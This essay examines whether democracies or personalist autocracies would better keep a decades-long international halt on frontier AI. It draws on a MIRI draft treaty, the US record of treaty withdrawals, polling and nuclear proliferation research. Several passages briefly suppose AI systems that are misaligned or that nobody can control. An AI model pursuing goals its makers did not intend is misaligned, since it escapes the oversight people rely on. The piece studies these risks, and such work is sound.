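# Democracies and autocracies as keepers of a long halt on frontier AI

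## What a decades-long halt asks of governments

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of a given time. A halt would be an international agreement to stop developing more capable ones for years or decades, and none exists today. Most people who propose a halt fear artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that would far outperform humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that such a system would pursue the goals its makers intend, which researchers call the alignment problem. The proposals also raise a question that political scientists have long studied in treaties, alliances and weapons programmes, about which kinds of government keep a difficult promise to a rival even after the leaders who made it have left.

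### What the agreement would forbid

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, published a draft treaty for a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Each party to the fifteen-article treaty would promise not to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence (ASI) and not to permit work that materially advances toward it.

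Since nobody can tell in advance which system would cross that line, the draft limits the computation used to train a model, which inspectors can measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to report the run beforehand, open its code and data to review, use only approved techniques and obtain written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. The draft would cap further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP.

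Companies were already exceeding these limits when the draft appeared. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which name a threshold. The MIRI ceiling is the lowest of the four. One other proposal would start its ban at 10^25 FLOP, and two would start at 10^27, a thousand times the MIRI ceiling.

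A ceiling on training works only if governments know where the chips are. The draft would require any cluster with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. At full speed, sixteen H100s perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second and would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. The owner of a cluster small enough to go unmonitored therefore could not train a forbidden model quickly.

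That arithmetic holds only if training methods don't improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. Over ten years at that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 59,000, and the sixteen chips would finish two years' work in under twenty minutes. A long halt therefore has to restrict research as well. The draft's research restrictions cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread over many small sites, and more efficient chips. The draft allows specific applications such as medical diagnosis, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that developers could still serve existing models to customers.

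Governments would also have to monitor how chips run existing models if someone trains a system that is dangerous merely to run, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the same draft. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 had not clearly reached that point, but warned that delay would make monitoring harder and more invasive.

### Who would run it

An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would track chips, review training runs and propose changes to the thresholds. The Council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. The body's director could change a threshold at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

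Under the consensus rule, neither Washington nor Beijing could loosen the limits alone. A new leadership that disliked the halt would have to persuade the other government, leave the agreement, or cheat. But the rule also applies to challenge inspections, the visits to suspected secret sites, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. To compensate, the draft has both countries independently verify other parties' compliance through inspections, monitoring and intelligence, and gives both everything the technical body learns.

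### Why some proposals run for decades

The draft sets no end date. The halt would last until AI development no longer threatens catastrophe, which Scher and colleagues expect could take decades. One possible condition they name for lifting it is a field of alignment research with a years-long record of solving its problems. Their argument rests on uncertainty. Experts disagree widely on how hard alignment is, and a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but still prove too short, whereas leaders who have prepared for a long halt can end it early. MIRI's governance team similarly wrote in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that the necessary assurance could require decades of dedicated research. Scher and colleagues add that leaders would want years in any case to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.

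Other proposals call for less time. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a five-year term in which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits, and allows for a two-year extension. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* would delay superintelligence until 2040. Some argue that a long halt defeats its own purpose, since alignment researchers learn most from experiments on capable models and could use such models as assistants. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems able to do this research might be misaligned, and that betting on them would be irresponsible. The disagreement depends on whether a model can be capable enough to help and still safe enough to use, which nobody has settled.

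The longest timetables for a halt come from people who doubt that today's researchers can solve alignment at all. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe enhancing human intelligence as the most promising of many things to do after a shutdown. They reason that smarter people would share the basic motives of the rest of humanity, while an AI might not. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who according to Mother Jones (2026) founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to make the case for editing the genes of human embryos, wants to raise a generation of such people through genetic engineering. He concedes in his *FAQ* that the children would need at least fifteen or twenty years to grow up, which makes the plan almost useless if dangerous AI arrives within fifteen. A halt would provide the extra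 years, and in his view a halt without some such long-term plan would waste the time it gained. Because the techniques are not ready yet and the grown children would still have to solve alignment, a halt built around this plan would run well past twenty years.

### What a keeper must do every year

Governments make most of the sacrifices for a halt after they sign it. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would forgo useful AI capabilities, give up the American technological lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. It would also leave existing chips in place so that people could keep using present-day AI, which means a government that changed its mind could resume development quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the supply chain instead, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Under the draft, then, governments would have to keep forgoing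 the benefits of more advanced AI while still having the means to pursue them.

A government would also have to enforce the halt within its own country. Under the draft agreement, each state would gather its large chip clusters into declared facilities within 120 days, update its register of them every 90 days, and empower a domestic agency to punish forbidden research. Governments have taken comparable steps before. The US Congress passed a law in 1998 to bind American companies to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and amended the Clean Air Act after the country ratified the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. A state's own armed forces and intelligence services may be harder to police than its companies. The draft allows lighter monitoring of their data centres, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the agreement look unfair.

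Governments would also have to admit foreign inspectors. American officials would work inside Chinese data centres and Chinese officials inside American ones. They would interview scientists, and auditors from both countries would work inside selected organisations. Once the Council had called a challenge inspection, the host would have 24 hours to open the site. Each government would have to protect citizens who reported its own violations and accept that other countries would offer them asylum, a duty that would burden open and closed societies very differently.

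Finally, a government would have to pass the commitment on to its successors, since no leader who signs a thirty-year halt can count on being in office when it ends. Some designs would make the halt depend less on those successors. The United States and China could, for example, install switches that let each shut down the other's chips, an option that Scher and colleagues mention but leave out of their draft. Where parties have no such control over each other, Finke expects reputation to be their main reason to comply. The halt would then depend on what each new government wanted and what its domestic institutions allowed.

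### Kinds of government

Those institutions differ, and most research on the subject starts from a classification of autocracies that the political scientist Barbara Geddes proposed in 1999. She asked who controls policy and appointments. Together with democracy, her main types give four kinds of government:

- In a democracy, voters choose the government in competitive elections that the incumbents can lose.
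- In a party-based autocracy, a ruling party controls access to office, and its institutions share power with the leader and can constrain him. Mexico was one for most of the twentieth century.
- In a military autocracy, a group of officers decides who rules and influences policy, as in Brazil between 1964 and 1985.
- In a personalist autocracy, one leader controls policy and appointments. He may wear a uniform or head a party, but neither the army nor the party can restrain him. Mobutu Sese Seko's Zaire is a standard case.

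Geddes allowed for mixtures, and later versions of her data added monarchies. The categories still fit some purposes badly, because a regime usually keeps one label for its whole life even if its leader's power changes greatly. The Soviet Communist Party ruled under both Stalin and Brezhnev, but Stalin could have members of its leadership shot, while Brezhnev depended on their support. The categories also don't distinguish elected leaders who dominate their parties from those who answer to them.

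Researchers therefore began to treat personalism, the concentration of power in one leader rather than in institutions, as a matter of degree. In *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz scored autocracies year by year on indicators such as whether the leader personally controls the security services, picks the party's executive committee and decides who gets high office. Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Wright applied the idea to democracies in *The Origins of Elected Strongmen* (2024), where they looked at how far a party serves as a vehicle for its leader, for instance whether the leader founded it. The two measures use different evidence, so their scores are not directly comparable. Yearly scores are useful for a long halt because a government that signs as a party-based autocracy may be close to one-man rule fifteen years later.

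### What holds a promise, and how it breaks

James Fearon introduced the idea of audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for breaking a public commitment, in a 1994 article on international crises. George H. W. Bush promised voters in 1988 that he would not raise taxes, accepted a tax increase in 1990, and was criticized for it throughout his losing campaign of 1992. Fearon expected democratic leaders to suffer more than autocrats for such breaches, which would make their public commitments more credible. But this requires an audience that learns of the breach, objects to it, and can punish the leader. If voters came to resent a halt as a burden on the economy, a leader might gain votes by ending it.

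The research needs to distinguish three ways a government can break its promise. Withdrawal means openly leaving an agreement by the procedure it provides, usually after a notice period. The United States did this in 2002 when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against long-range missiles. Abrogation means breaking or ending an agreement early, in violation of its terms. Russia's suspension of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, is a recent but disputed example. The treaty had a withdrawal clause but no suspension clause, and Russia justified the step by alleging American non-compliance. A secret violation means breaking an agreement while claiming to keep it. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but kept developing biological weapons, as Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. A government can face audience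 costs as soon as it withdraws from or abrogates an agreement, but for a secret violation only after someone exposes it.

Compliance with past treaties can be a misleading guide to who keeps promises. States mostly sign agreements they already expect to keep, so a good record may show only that the promise was easy, a distortion known as a selection effect. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that high compliance often reflects treaties that require little more than states would have done anyway. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, for example, has 95 signatories by Finke's account and none has withdrawn, but no state with nuclear weapons has signed. A halt would require the two leading AI powers to give up something they are pursuing, so compliance rates from easier treaties probably overstate how well it would last.

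### Three positions on who can keep a halt

Some argue that democracies are poor keepers of a long halt because of electoral turnover, the replacement of a government through elections, especially by a party with different supporters. Turnover regularly brings in leaders who did not make the promise to halt and may have campaigned against it. Others see more danger in personalist autocracies, where the promise depends on one leader and nobody around him can stop a violation or safely reveal it. A third view is that the type of government matters less than what a state would gain by resuming development, whether it has the means, and whether others would catch it.

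The positions differ on whether agreements usually survive a change of leader. If they do, elections are less of a threat than they seem, and an autocrat's long tenure is less of an advantage. The positions also differ on how well a closed government can hide forbidden work from foreign intelligence, and on whether a hidden breach does more damage than an announced exit. The interests view poses a harder test for both of its rivals, which is whether the type of government still predicts who breaks the promise among states with similar incentives and capabilities. The first two positions could both be right about the failure they describe, since critics of elections are mostly concerned with open withdrawal and critics of one-man rule with secret violation.

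## The case that elections make democracies unreliable

The case against democracies as keepers of a halt starts with how often their leaders change. American voters can elect the same president only twice, so a thirty-year halt would normally need at least four presidents to keep it, and any successor could win office by promising to end it. Critics of elections therefore think that China, or any other partner, would have little reason to rely on the first president's signature.

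### Why a new government might disown the promise

Political scientists have often called democracies reliable allies because their alliances last longer than those of other states. Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, questioned that inference. Governments sign alliances to make their promises of help more believable. Democracies may keep written alliances longer because their unwritten promises are weaker, so they gain more from signing. Gartzke and Gleditsch describe democracies as "most improved" by formal commitments.

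The case rests on three features of democratic politics. First, elections periodically replace one governing coalition with another, and each has reason to favour its own supporters. A new government can therefore gain by dropping a commitment that benefited its predecessor's voters at the expense of its own. Second, most voters don't follow foreign policy, because it takes time and a single vote rarely changes anything. A leader who breaks a promise that few voters knew about faces almost no audience costs. Third, organised interests have enough at stake to follow foreign policy, and they can press the government for whatever exit from a commitment suits them.

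A halt on frontier AI would be vulnerable in all three ways. AI developers and their investors would know how much money it cost them. Everyone else would have to judge the value of preventing a catastrophe that hadn't happened, relying on experts who disagree about how likely it was. A party that drew its money or votes from regions with idle data centres would have a reason to campaign against the agreement.

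Gartzke and Gleditsch tested their argument by looking at whether allies intervened in conflicts, rather than at how many alliances states had or how long those alliances lasted. An alliance can last for decades without being invoked, so its duration doesn't show whether either member would have fought. Their results suggest that democracies are less reliable allies by this measure.

The finding is hard to apply to a halt. Attackers choose their targets, and they are more likely to strike a country whose allies they expect to stay out of the war. The promises that enemies believed most may never have been tested, because no war took place. Staying out of a war is not always a breach. Italy remained neutral in 1914, arguing that its alliance with Germany and Austria-Hungary was defensive and that Austria had started the war. We also can't tell from a gap between democracies and other states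 which of the three features produced it. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel later examined directly whether new coalitions break their predecessors' alliances.

The two promises also differ because an ally has to act at one moment, publicly and at great sacrifice, while a party to a halt has to refrain, year after year, from something most voters never see. That could make a halt easier to keep, since doing nothing is the default, or easier to abandon, since few people would notice the first steps.

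### What changes when the other side wins

If changes of government make promises fragile, it should matter which party wins. Brazil signed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons under President Michel Temer. Ratification stalled under the far-right Jair Bolsonaro and resumed under the left-wing Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. *Leader ideology and state commitment to multilateral treaties* (Vignoli and Onderco, 2024) examines how general such swings are. It combines ratification dates for 350 multilateral treaties concluded since 1945 with data classifying the leaders of 165 countries as left, centre or right, and estimates how long each kind of leader took to ratify.

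Across all countries, left-wing leaders took an average of 6.9 years and right-wing leaders 7.4. The gap came almost entirely from democracies, where the left took about 6.2 years and the right almost 6.9. In other states every kind of leader took a little under eight years. Critics of elections would predict this pattern, since a leader's outlook affects policy more where voters choose the leader.

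The period mattered even more. During the Cold War, left-wing leaders ratified about 1.4 years sooner than right-wing ones. Among democracies, the gap exceeded two and a half years in the 1960s and again in the 1980s. It disappeared after 1989, which Vignoli and Onderco attribute partly to left and right moving closer together on foreign policy. When they divided their sample by both period and type of government, autocracies also showed a small gap during the Cold War, and neither group showed one afterwards.

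This study gives only limited support to the case against elections. It measures how quickly states join treaties, and a leader who is slow to ratify a new agreement might still keep an old one. Only 13 of the 350 treaties concern disarmament, the category closest to a halt. The gap between left- and right-wing governments is eight months in a process that takes more than six years, and such a delay is much less serious than repudiating a treaty. Even under right-wing governments, democracies ratified sooner than the average autocracy.

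### The American record

The best-known evidence for this position comes from the United States. Since 2001, its presidents have withdrawn from three prominent agreements that their predecessors had made, and from one of them twice. All of these withdrawals came under Republican presidents, although Vignoli and Onderco find no partisan gap in ratification worldwide after the Cold War. The United States may be an exception, or leaving a treaty may be more partisan than joining one.

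| | Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Iran nuclear deal | Paris Agreement on climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form in the US | Treaty that the Senate approved 88–2 in 1972 | Unsigned political commitment, which the UN Security Council endorsed | Executive agreement that Barack Obama accepted without a Senate vote |
| Period of US participation | October 1972 to June 2002 | January 2016 to May 2018 | November 2016 to November 2020; February 2021 to January 2026 |
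| Who decided to leave | George W. Bush | Donald Trump | Donald Trump, both times |
| Notice | Six months, as the treaty required | No exit procedure; US sanctions returned in stages after 90 and 180 days | One year, as the agreement required |
| Had the other side changed first? | The Soviet Union had dissolved, but Russia wanted to keep the treaty | No; UN inspectors reported that Iran was within the limits | No other party had left |

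The ABM Treaty ruled out nationwide missile defences so that neither superpower could hope to strike first and survive the reply. George W. Bush had campaigned for such a defence in 2000, and in December 2001 he gave notice of withdrawal, citing the danger of missile attack by terrorists and hostile smaller states. Russia responded by declaring itself no longer bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. The change of president clearly mattered, but it was not the only cause of the withdrawal. In 1999 the Senate had voted 97 to 3 for a bill that made national missile defence American policy, and Bill Clinton, a Democrat, had signed it. The treaty had also survived three earlier changes of party in the White House and lasted almost thirty years, about as long as some proposed halts.

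The Iran deal fits the critics' argument much better. Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium, and in return the United States and others lifted sanctions. In 2015, before the negotiations had finished, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". Trump campaigned against the deal and left it sixteen months after taking office. He objected that its limits would expire and that it ignored Iran's missiles, both of which had been true when Obama agreed to it. Iran began to exceed the limits a year after Trump left. A new coalition had rejected terms its predecessor accepted, though Iran had done nothing to prompt it.

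Politicians don't always wait for an election to attack such deals. Trump signed a new agreement with Iran in June 2026 to suspend a four-month war. Within days, leading politicians of both parties were attacking it as a capitulation, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *With US-Iran negotiations on the verge of breakdown, Democrats, Republicans intensify attack* (2026), a partisan source.

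American policy on the Paris Agreement reversed at every change of party in the White House. Trump announced the first exit in June 2017, but no country could give notice until three years after the agreement entered into force, and an exit took effect a year after notice. The United States therefore left on 4 November 2020, the day after Trump faced re-election. The delay let voters choose a new president before the exit had done much damage. Joe Biden won and applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the country was back in within a month. When Trump ordered the second exit on his own first day in 2025, the three-year wait had expired and only the one-year notice period remained.

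Trump's 2019 withdrawal from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of missiles, is weaker evidence that elections make democracies unreliable, because the United States had already accused Russia of cheating.

Legal form seems to track how long these agreements lasted, which would fit Gartzke and Gleditsch's view that democracies' informal commitments are the problem. The Senate-approved treaty lasted longest and the unsigned deal broke first. But there are only three cases, and the weaker form may itself reflect weak domestic support. Asked in 2015 why the Iran deal was not a treaty, Secretary of State John Kerry told Congress that getting treaties through the Senate had become impossible. Presidents turn to informal agreements when they lack the sixty-seven votes a treaty needs, so these agreements tend to have strong domestic opponents from the start. A halt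 that won two-thirds of the Senate might last longer mainly because both parties had wanted it.

### Why a president can leave without the Senate

The US Constitution lets the president make treaties only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, but it sets no procedure for leaving them. In the nineteenth century presidents usually ended treaties together with Congress, but in the twentieth they increasingly acted alone. When Jimmy Carter gave notice in 1978 that he would end the defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. In 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case without deciding who was right. Four justices considered the dispute a political question for the president and Congress to settle. A fifth thought it premature because Congress as a whole had not opposed the president. In 2002, thirty-two members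 of the House sued over the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, and a federal district court dismissed their case, also without ruling on the merits.

A U.S. president who gives notice under a treaty's own terms will probably succeed in withdrawing from it, though no court has confirmed this power. Agreements that never went to the Senate are even easier to leave, since a president can undo what a predecessor did alone.

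Congress can try to make it harder for a president to leave a treaty. A 2023 law forbids the president to withdraw from NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Congress could pass a similar provision for a halt, but nobody has tested the NATO law in court, and the executive branch has resisted much milder limits. In 2020, Justice Department lawyers argued that Congress could not even require advance notice before the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights over members' territory. A sturdier option may be to write the limits on training and chips into an ordinary statute. The statute would remain in force after the United States left the treaty, so a president who wanted companies to resume training would have to persuade a majority in Congress to repeal it or refuse to enforce it.

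### The same argument about an AI pause

Most suspicion about a US-China pause on AI falls on China. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one speaker proposes a transparent agreement that both countries could enforce, and the other keeps giving the typical reply that China will race ahead while America stops. Some people in the wider debate also question whether any American administration could keep its word on a pause, even under a treaty that Congress had passed, and say they would trust an American signature no more than a Chinese one. They can point to AI policy itself, since Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on the day he returned to office.

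Others restate the parts of Gartzke and Gleditsch's argument that concern voters and organised interests, usually without mentioning elections. The LessWrong post *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen* contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. Anyone can understand that a bomb destroys a city, but the danger from superintelligence is abstract and easy to dismiss as science fiction. Companies also never sold nuclear weapons to the public for profit, whereas the systems a halt would restrict can write software and help to discover drugs. The post uses these points to explain why governments won't sign a halt. The same points would apply at least as strongly to a government that inherited one, because the warnings that moved its predecessor would have faded and the forgone products would have become more valuable.

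A Chinese government that accepted this reasoning could sensibly refuse to sign, or it could sign and prepare for an American exit by keeping its chips, engineers and plans ready. American officials might read those preparations as bad faith, which would give the next president a reason to leave.

### Would voters defend a halt?

The main reply to the critics is that voters may want the restraint, in which case a candidate who promised to end it would lose support. American polls offer some evidence for this. In July and August 2025, the polling firm Verasight told 1,509 adults that some experts wanted to suspend work temporarily on AI "that can outperform humans at most tasks" until governments had adopted stronger regulations, and asked whether they supported the idea. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that about 67% were in favour, including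 36% strongly, and 16% were opposed. The campaign group PauseAI cited support of 64 to 69% after the first AI safety summit in 2023, so the 2025 result does not look like a passing reaction to one news story.

A second survey from autumn 2025 covered something closer to superintelligence. For the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), pollsters asked 2,000 adults about superhuman AI, defined as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". Respondents were told that companies intended to build it and that supporters and critics disagreed about whether anyone should. Some 64% said either that nobody should ever develop it (30%) or that developers should wait until they had confirmed it was safe and controllable. Only 5% backed fast, unregulated development, according to the institute's summary, *Americans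 want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025). The institute campaigns for limits on AI, and its list of possible harms included human extinction, but respondents read arguments for both sides.

Voters' support for a halt depends on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, compared support for a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves them safe, with support for other policies. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. They also agreed, by 82%, that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Most voters seem to want proof of safety and would accept a halt as a way of getting it, but many would prefer a route that lets development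 continue. An opponent of a halt could therefore sound moderate by promising to replace the agreement with strict domestic standards.

Other recent polls show general unease about AI. Quinnipiac University (2026) found more concern than excitement about AI and little trust in it. In an Economist/YouGov poll covered in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), 71% thought development was moving too fast. These polls don't measure willingness to keep a promise to China. The AI Policy Institute found that 55% of voters supported coordinating standards with allies, a much smaller commitment than admitting Chinese inspectors, and larger majorities wanted to keep advanced AI from American adversaries. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 59% considered competition with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI. Pew Research Center (2026)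 reported that 36% of Americans believe China is ahead in AI and only 12% believe the United States is. A candidate could tell voters who believe China is ahead that the halt was keeping the United States in second place.

Majority opposition also did little to prevent the earlier exits. In a CNN poll days before Trump left the Iran deal, 63% of Americans wanted to stay in it. In a Washington Post–ABC News poll after he first announced that the US would leave the Paris Agreement, 59% opposed the decision and 28% supported it. Trump had promised both exits to his own supporters, who mostly approved, and neither issue decided many votes. A president faces audience costs from the people he needs for re-election or for passing his programme, and they can want the opposite of what most voters want.

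Voters are less divided by party on AI than on climate change or Iran, which favours the defenders of elections. In the AI Policy Institute survey, Democrats and Republicans were one point apart on whether companies should have to show they can control smarter-than-human systems before building them. While that agreement lasts, a change of party would not bring in a coalition whose voters want the opposite, and the critics would have to base their case on lobbying and inattention. But it may not last. In the late 1990s, Gallup found Republicans and Democrats within a few points of each other on whether global warming had begun, and by 2008 more than thirty points separated them. If one president negotiated a halt and the other party attacked it, voters would have a reason to divide in the same way.

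Elections can also bring a country back into an agreement, as when Biden rejoined the Paris climate accord, but a halt on frontier AI would be harder to rejoin. If American companies had resumed training in the meantime, more capable models would already exist, China would probably have resumed too, and the next president would have to negotiate a new agreement on a more dangerous technology.

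## The case that one-man rule is the greater danger

An American president who abandoned a halt would have to tell the world, but the ruler of a personalist autocracy could decide alone to resume development and tell only the people he needed. Those who consider one-man rule the greater danger accept that elections disrupt commitments. They argue that such a ruler has more reason than other leaders to want a forbidden technology, and fewer people around him who could stop him from getting it.

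### Why nobody could stop him

A leader faces audience costs only if somebody can impose them. In a party-based autocracy, senior officials often can, because they owe their careers to the party and may well keep their posts under a different leader. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from the Soviet leadership in 1964, partly because of foreign gambles such as sending missiles to Cuba.

Weeks (2012), in *Strongmen and Straw Men*, used this difference to explain which autocracies start military conflicts. She classified regimes by whether insiders can hold the leader to account and whether those insiders are civilians or officers, since civilians tend to be warier of using force. In personalist regimes no insiders can restrain or remove the leader, and the men who rise to lead them are often unusually ready to use violence. Weeks found that autocracies with powerful civilian elites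 were no more belligerent than democracies, while personalist regimes started more conflicts.

Personalist rulers work to keep their officials weak. *Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks 2012), a draft study of nuclear weapons programmes, describes some of the methods. Saddam Hussein gave important offices to relatives and cronies. Haile Selassie of Ethiopia promoted nobodies who posed no threat, and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya kept reorganising whole institutions so that no rival could build a base. Some rulers involve insiders in the regime's crimes, so that the insiders expect to fall with it. An official in such a system who learned of a secret AI project would have no colleagues he could safely tell.

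The same fear keeps bad news from the ruler. The political scientist Malfrid Braut-Hegghammer reconstructed the Iraqi and Libyan nuclear programmes from documents and interviews with scientists and former officials. In Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016), she reports that the heads of Iraq's programme hid major failures and delays from Saddam Hussein. He realised that his scientists weren't telling him everything, but he had no institution that could audit them. Neither he nor Gaddafi had a realistic idea of how long a bomb would take.

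A ruler this badly informed might break a halt because he wrongly believed a secret project was well hidden or nearly finished. He might also fail to keep a promise he meant to honour. Saddam Hussein's own son-in-law sought sensitive foreign help for the nuclear programme, against Saddam's cardinal rule for it. If Saddam couldn't control a project he wanted, foreign governments would have reason to doubt that a similar ruler could enforce a research ban across his whole country.

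### Why he might want to break the halt

Way and Weeks distinguish a country's security from its ruler's. Dictators mostly lose power to insiders or their own security forces, so a strong army protects a ruler from invasion but also threatens him. Saddam Hussein limited communication even between senior officers, which made it almost impossible for Iraqi commanders to coordinate their units or train them properly. Nuclear weapons offer a way around this problem because scientists, rather than soldiers, build them. Once the weapons exist, foreign powers become much more reluctant to invade or sponsor a revolt.

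Advanced AI might attract such a ruler even more. AI systems that watched officials, read their messages or operated weapons would let him depend on fewer people, which would help protect him from a palace coup in a way that a bomb can't. However, existing models may be enough for much of this, and most designs for a halt would leave them in use. He would need to break the halt only for something they couldn't do, such as gaining a military lead over foreign rivals. He also has a personal reason to keep the halt, because an AI that nobody can control could end his hold on power. That should frighten him, provided that someone dares to pass on the warning and he believes it.

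A personalist ruler may also find the punishment for a violation easier to bear. North Korea kept funding its nuclear programme while its people starved in the 1990s. A dictator can blame sanctions on foreign enemies and draw his own income from the treasury. However, Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright found in 2010 that sanctions destabilise personalist dictators more than party or military rulers, perhaps because personalist dictators often need money from abroad to pay their supporters. Way and Weeks suspect that this finding reflects a selection effect, since other autocrats may risk sanctions only when they have strong support at home. If Escribà-Folch and Wright are right, the threat of sanctions would deter a personalist ruler at least as well as anyone else, provided other countries could detect the breach.

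Finally, a personalist ruler's commitment depends on him personally. A democracy that joined a halt would pass statutes and set up an agency, and a party-based autocracy would assign the work to ministries whose officials have careers to protect. In either system, a new leader who wanted to resume development would have to overrule or replace the officials in charge. A personalist ruler can order compliance without building any institution that would outlast him, and he has reason not to create one strong enough to refuse him. Foreign governments would be relying on his continued interest while he lived and on an unknown successor afterwards, and personalist regimes tend to collapse sooner than party-based ones.

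### Who has tried to build nuclear weapons

For years, most researchers on nuclear proliferation thought that the type of government hardly mattered. In 2004, Sonali Singh and Christopher Way found that democracy had no clear effect. In 2007, Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke called claims about domestic politics "much exaggerated". In 2009, Matthew Kroenig even found that democracies were more prone to proliferate, which he attributed to domestic pressure for nuclear development. These studies placed governments on a scale from autocracy to democracy, so they grouped dictators whom a party could remove with dictators whom nobody could remove.

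Way reversed his earlier conclusion in *Making It Personal* (2014), the published version of his study with Weeks. They scored autocracies on eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether specialists regarded the politburo as a rubber stamp. The questions were much like the indicators that Geddes, Wright and Frantz later used. A regime counted as personalist if more than half the answers were yes, and few regimes scored near that threshold. Because the scores track the leader's power, Stalin and Mao count as personalist, while Khrushchev and Jiang Zemin do not.

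The analysis covers 1946 to 2009 and treats each country in each year as one observation. The simplest model has nearly 8,000 observations from 188 countries. A country leaves the data once it has the bomb. Scholars disagree about when some programmes began and whether Sweden's or Egypt's efforts counted as programmes, so Way and Weeks ran every test on two lists of dates.

They used logistic regression to estimate how much each factor changed the odds that a country was pursuing nuclear weapons. Every model accounted for how long the country had gone without a programme and, as a rough measure of danger, how many neighbours it had. Later models added military and industrial capability and income per person.

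Way and Weeks left a country's history of conflict out of their main models because personalist rulers start more conflicts, and conflicts may push a country toward nuclear weapons. They compare the problem to measuring what education does for earnings. Education raises pay partly by getting people into better occupations, so comparing only people in the same occupation would misjudge its effect. Controlling for the number of a country's neighbours avoids this problem because a ruler can't easily change that number.

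The figures below are from the 2012 draft, and the odds ratios are calculated from its coefficients.

| | Singh and Way's dates | Jo and Gartzke's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of years in which personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons | 7% | 5.4% |
| Share of years in which all other governments were | about 2.1% | about 2.7% |
| Odds for personalist regimes relative to others, simplest model | 11 times | 25 times |
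| The same, with all controls and without the smallest economies | 5 times | 6 times |
| Chance of starting a programme in a given year, relative to others | 2.5 to 3 times | 2.4 to 3.2 times |

The odds fall from the third row to the fourth mainly because economic data are missing for the years after 2000, when North Korea acquired the bomb. The effect also held when Way and Weeks replaced the number of neighbours with four different measures of rivalry and conflict, when they compared countries only with themselves over time, and when they dropped North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya one at a time. Autocracies that were not personalist did not differ significantly from democracies.

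The last row is the most relevant to a halt. A regime that pursues the bomb for thirty years and fails adds thirty years to the totals, so incompetence alone could produce some of the gap in the other rows. Way and Weeks therefore estimated separately how likely each government was to start a programme. Personalist regimes were also more likely to start one, but the effect was smaller and less certain. The two lists contain only 17 and 15 starts, and half of the eight estimates miss the usual 5% threshold for significance.

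Seeking a weapon is also different from breaking a promise. Many of these programmes began before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it. Iraq and Libya are closer to a halt, since both pursued weapons while they were members. Way and Weeks also cite Steven Miller and Scott Sagan, who argue that democracies' commitments under the NPT have been more durable. That fits the case against one-man rule, though the democracies that joined may already have wanted the bomb less.

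### Countries that stop short of the bomb

The closest nuclear parallel to a government that keeps its chips during a halt is a country that has no nuclear weapon but can enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Researchers call this ability nuclear latency. In *When personalism matters*, Kim (2024) used data from 1945 to 2000 to study whether the type of government affects how such countries behave.

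Personalist regimes were more likely to have this capability, with a predicted probability of 9.9% against 5.3% for other governments. The capability also raised the chance that a state would start a military dispute with another in a given year from about 0.015% to 0.021%, an increase of roughly 40%. The increase was larger where the leader had more personal power, and Kim found it statistically significant only above about 0.66 on a 0-to-1 scale of personalism.

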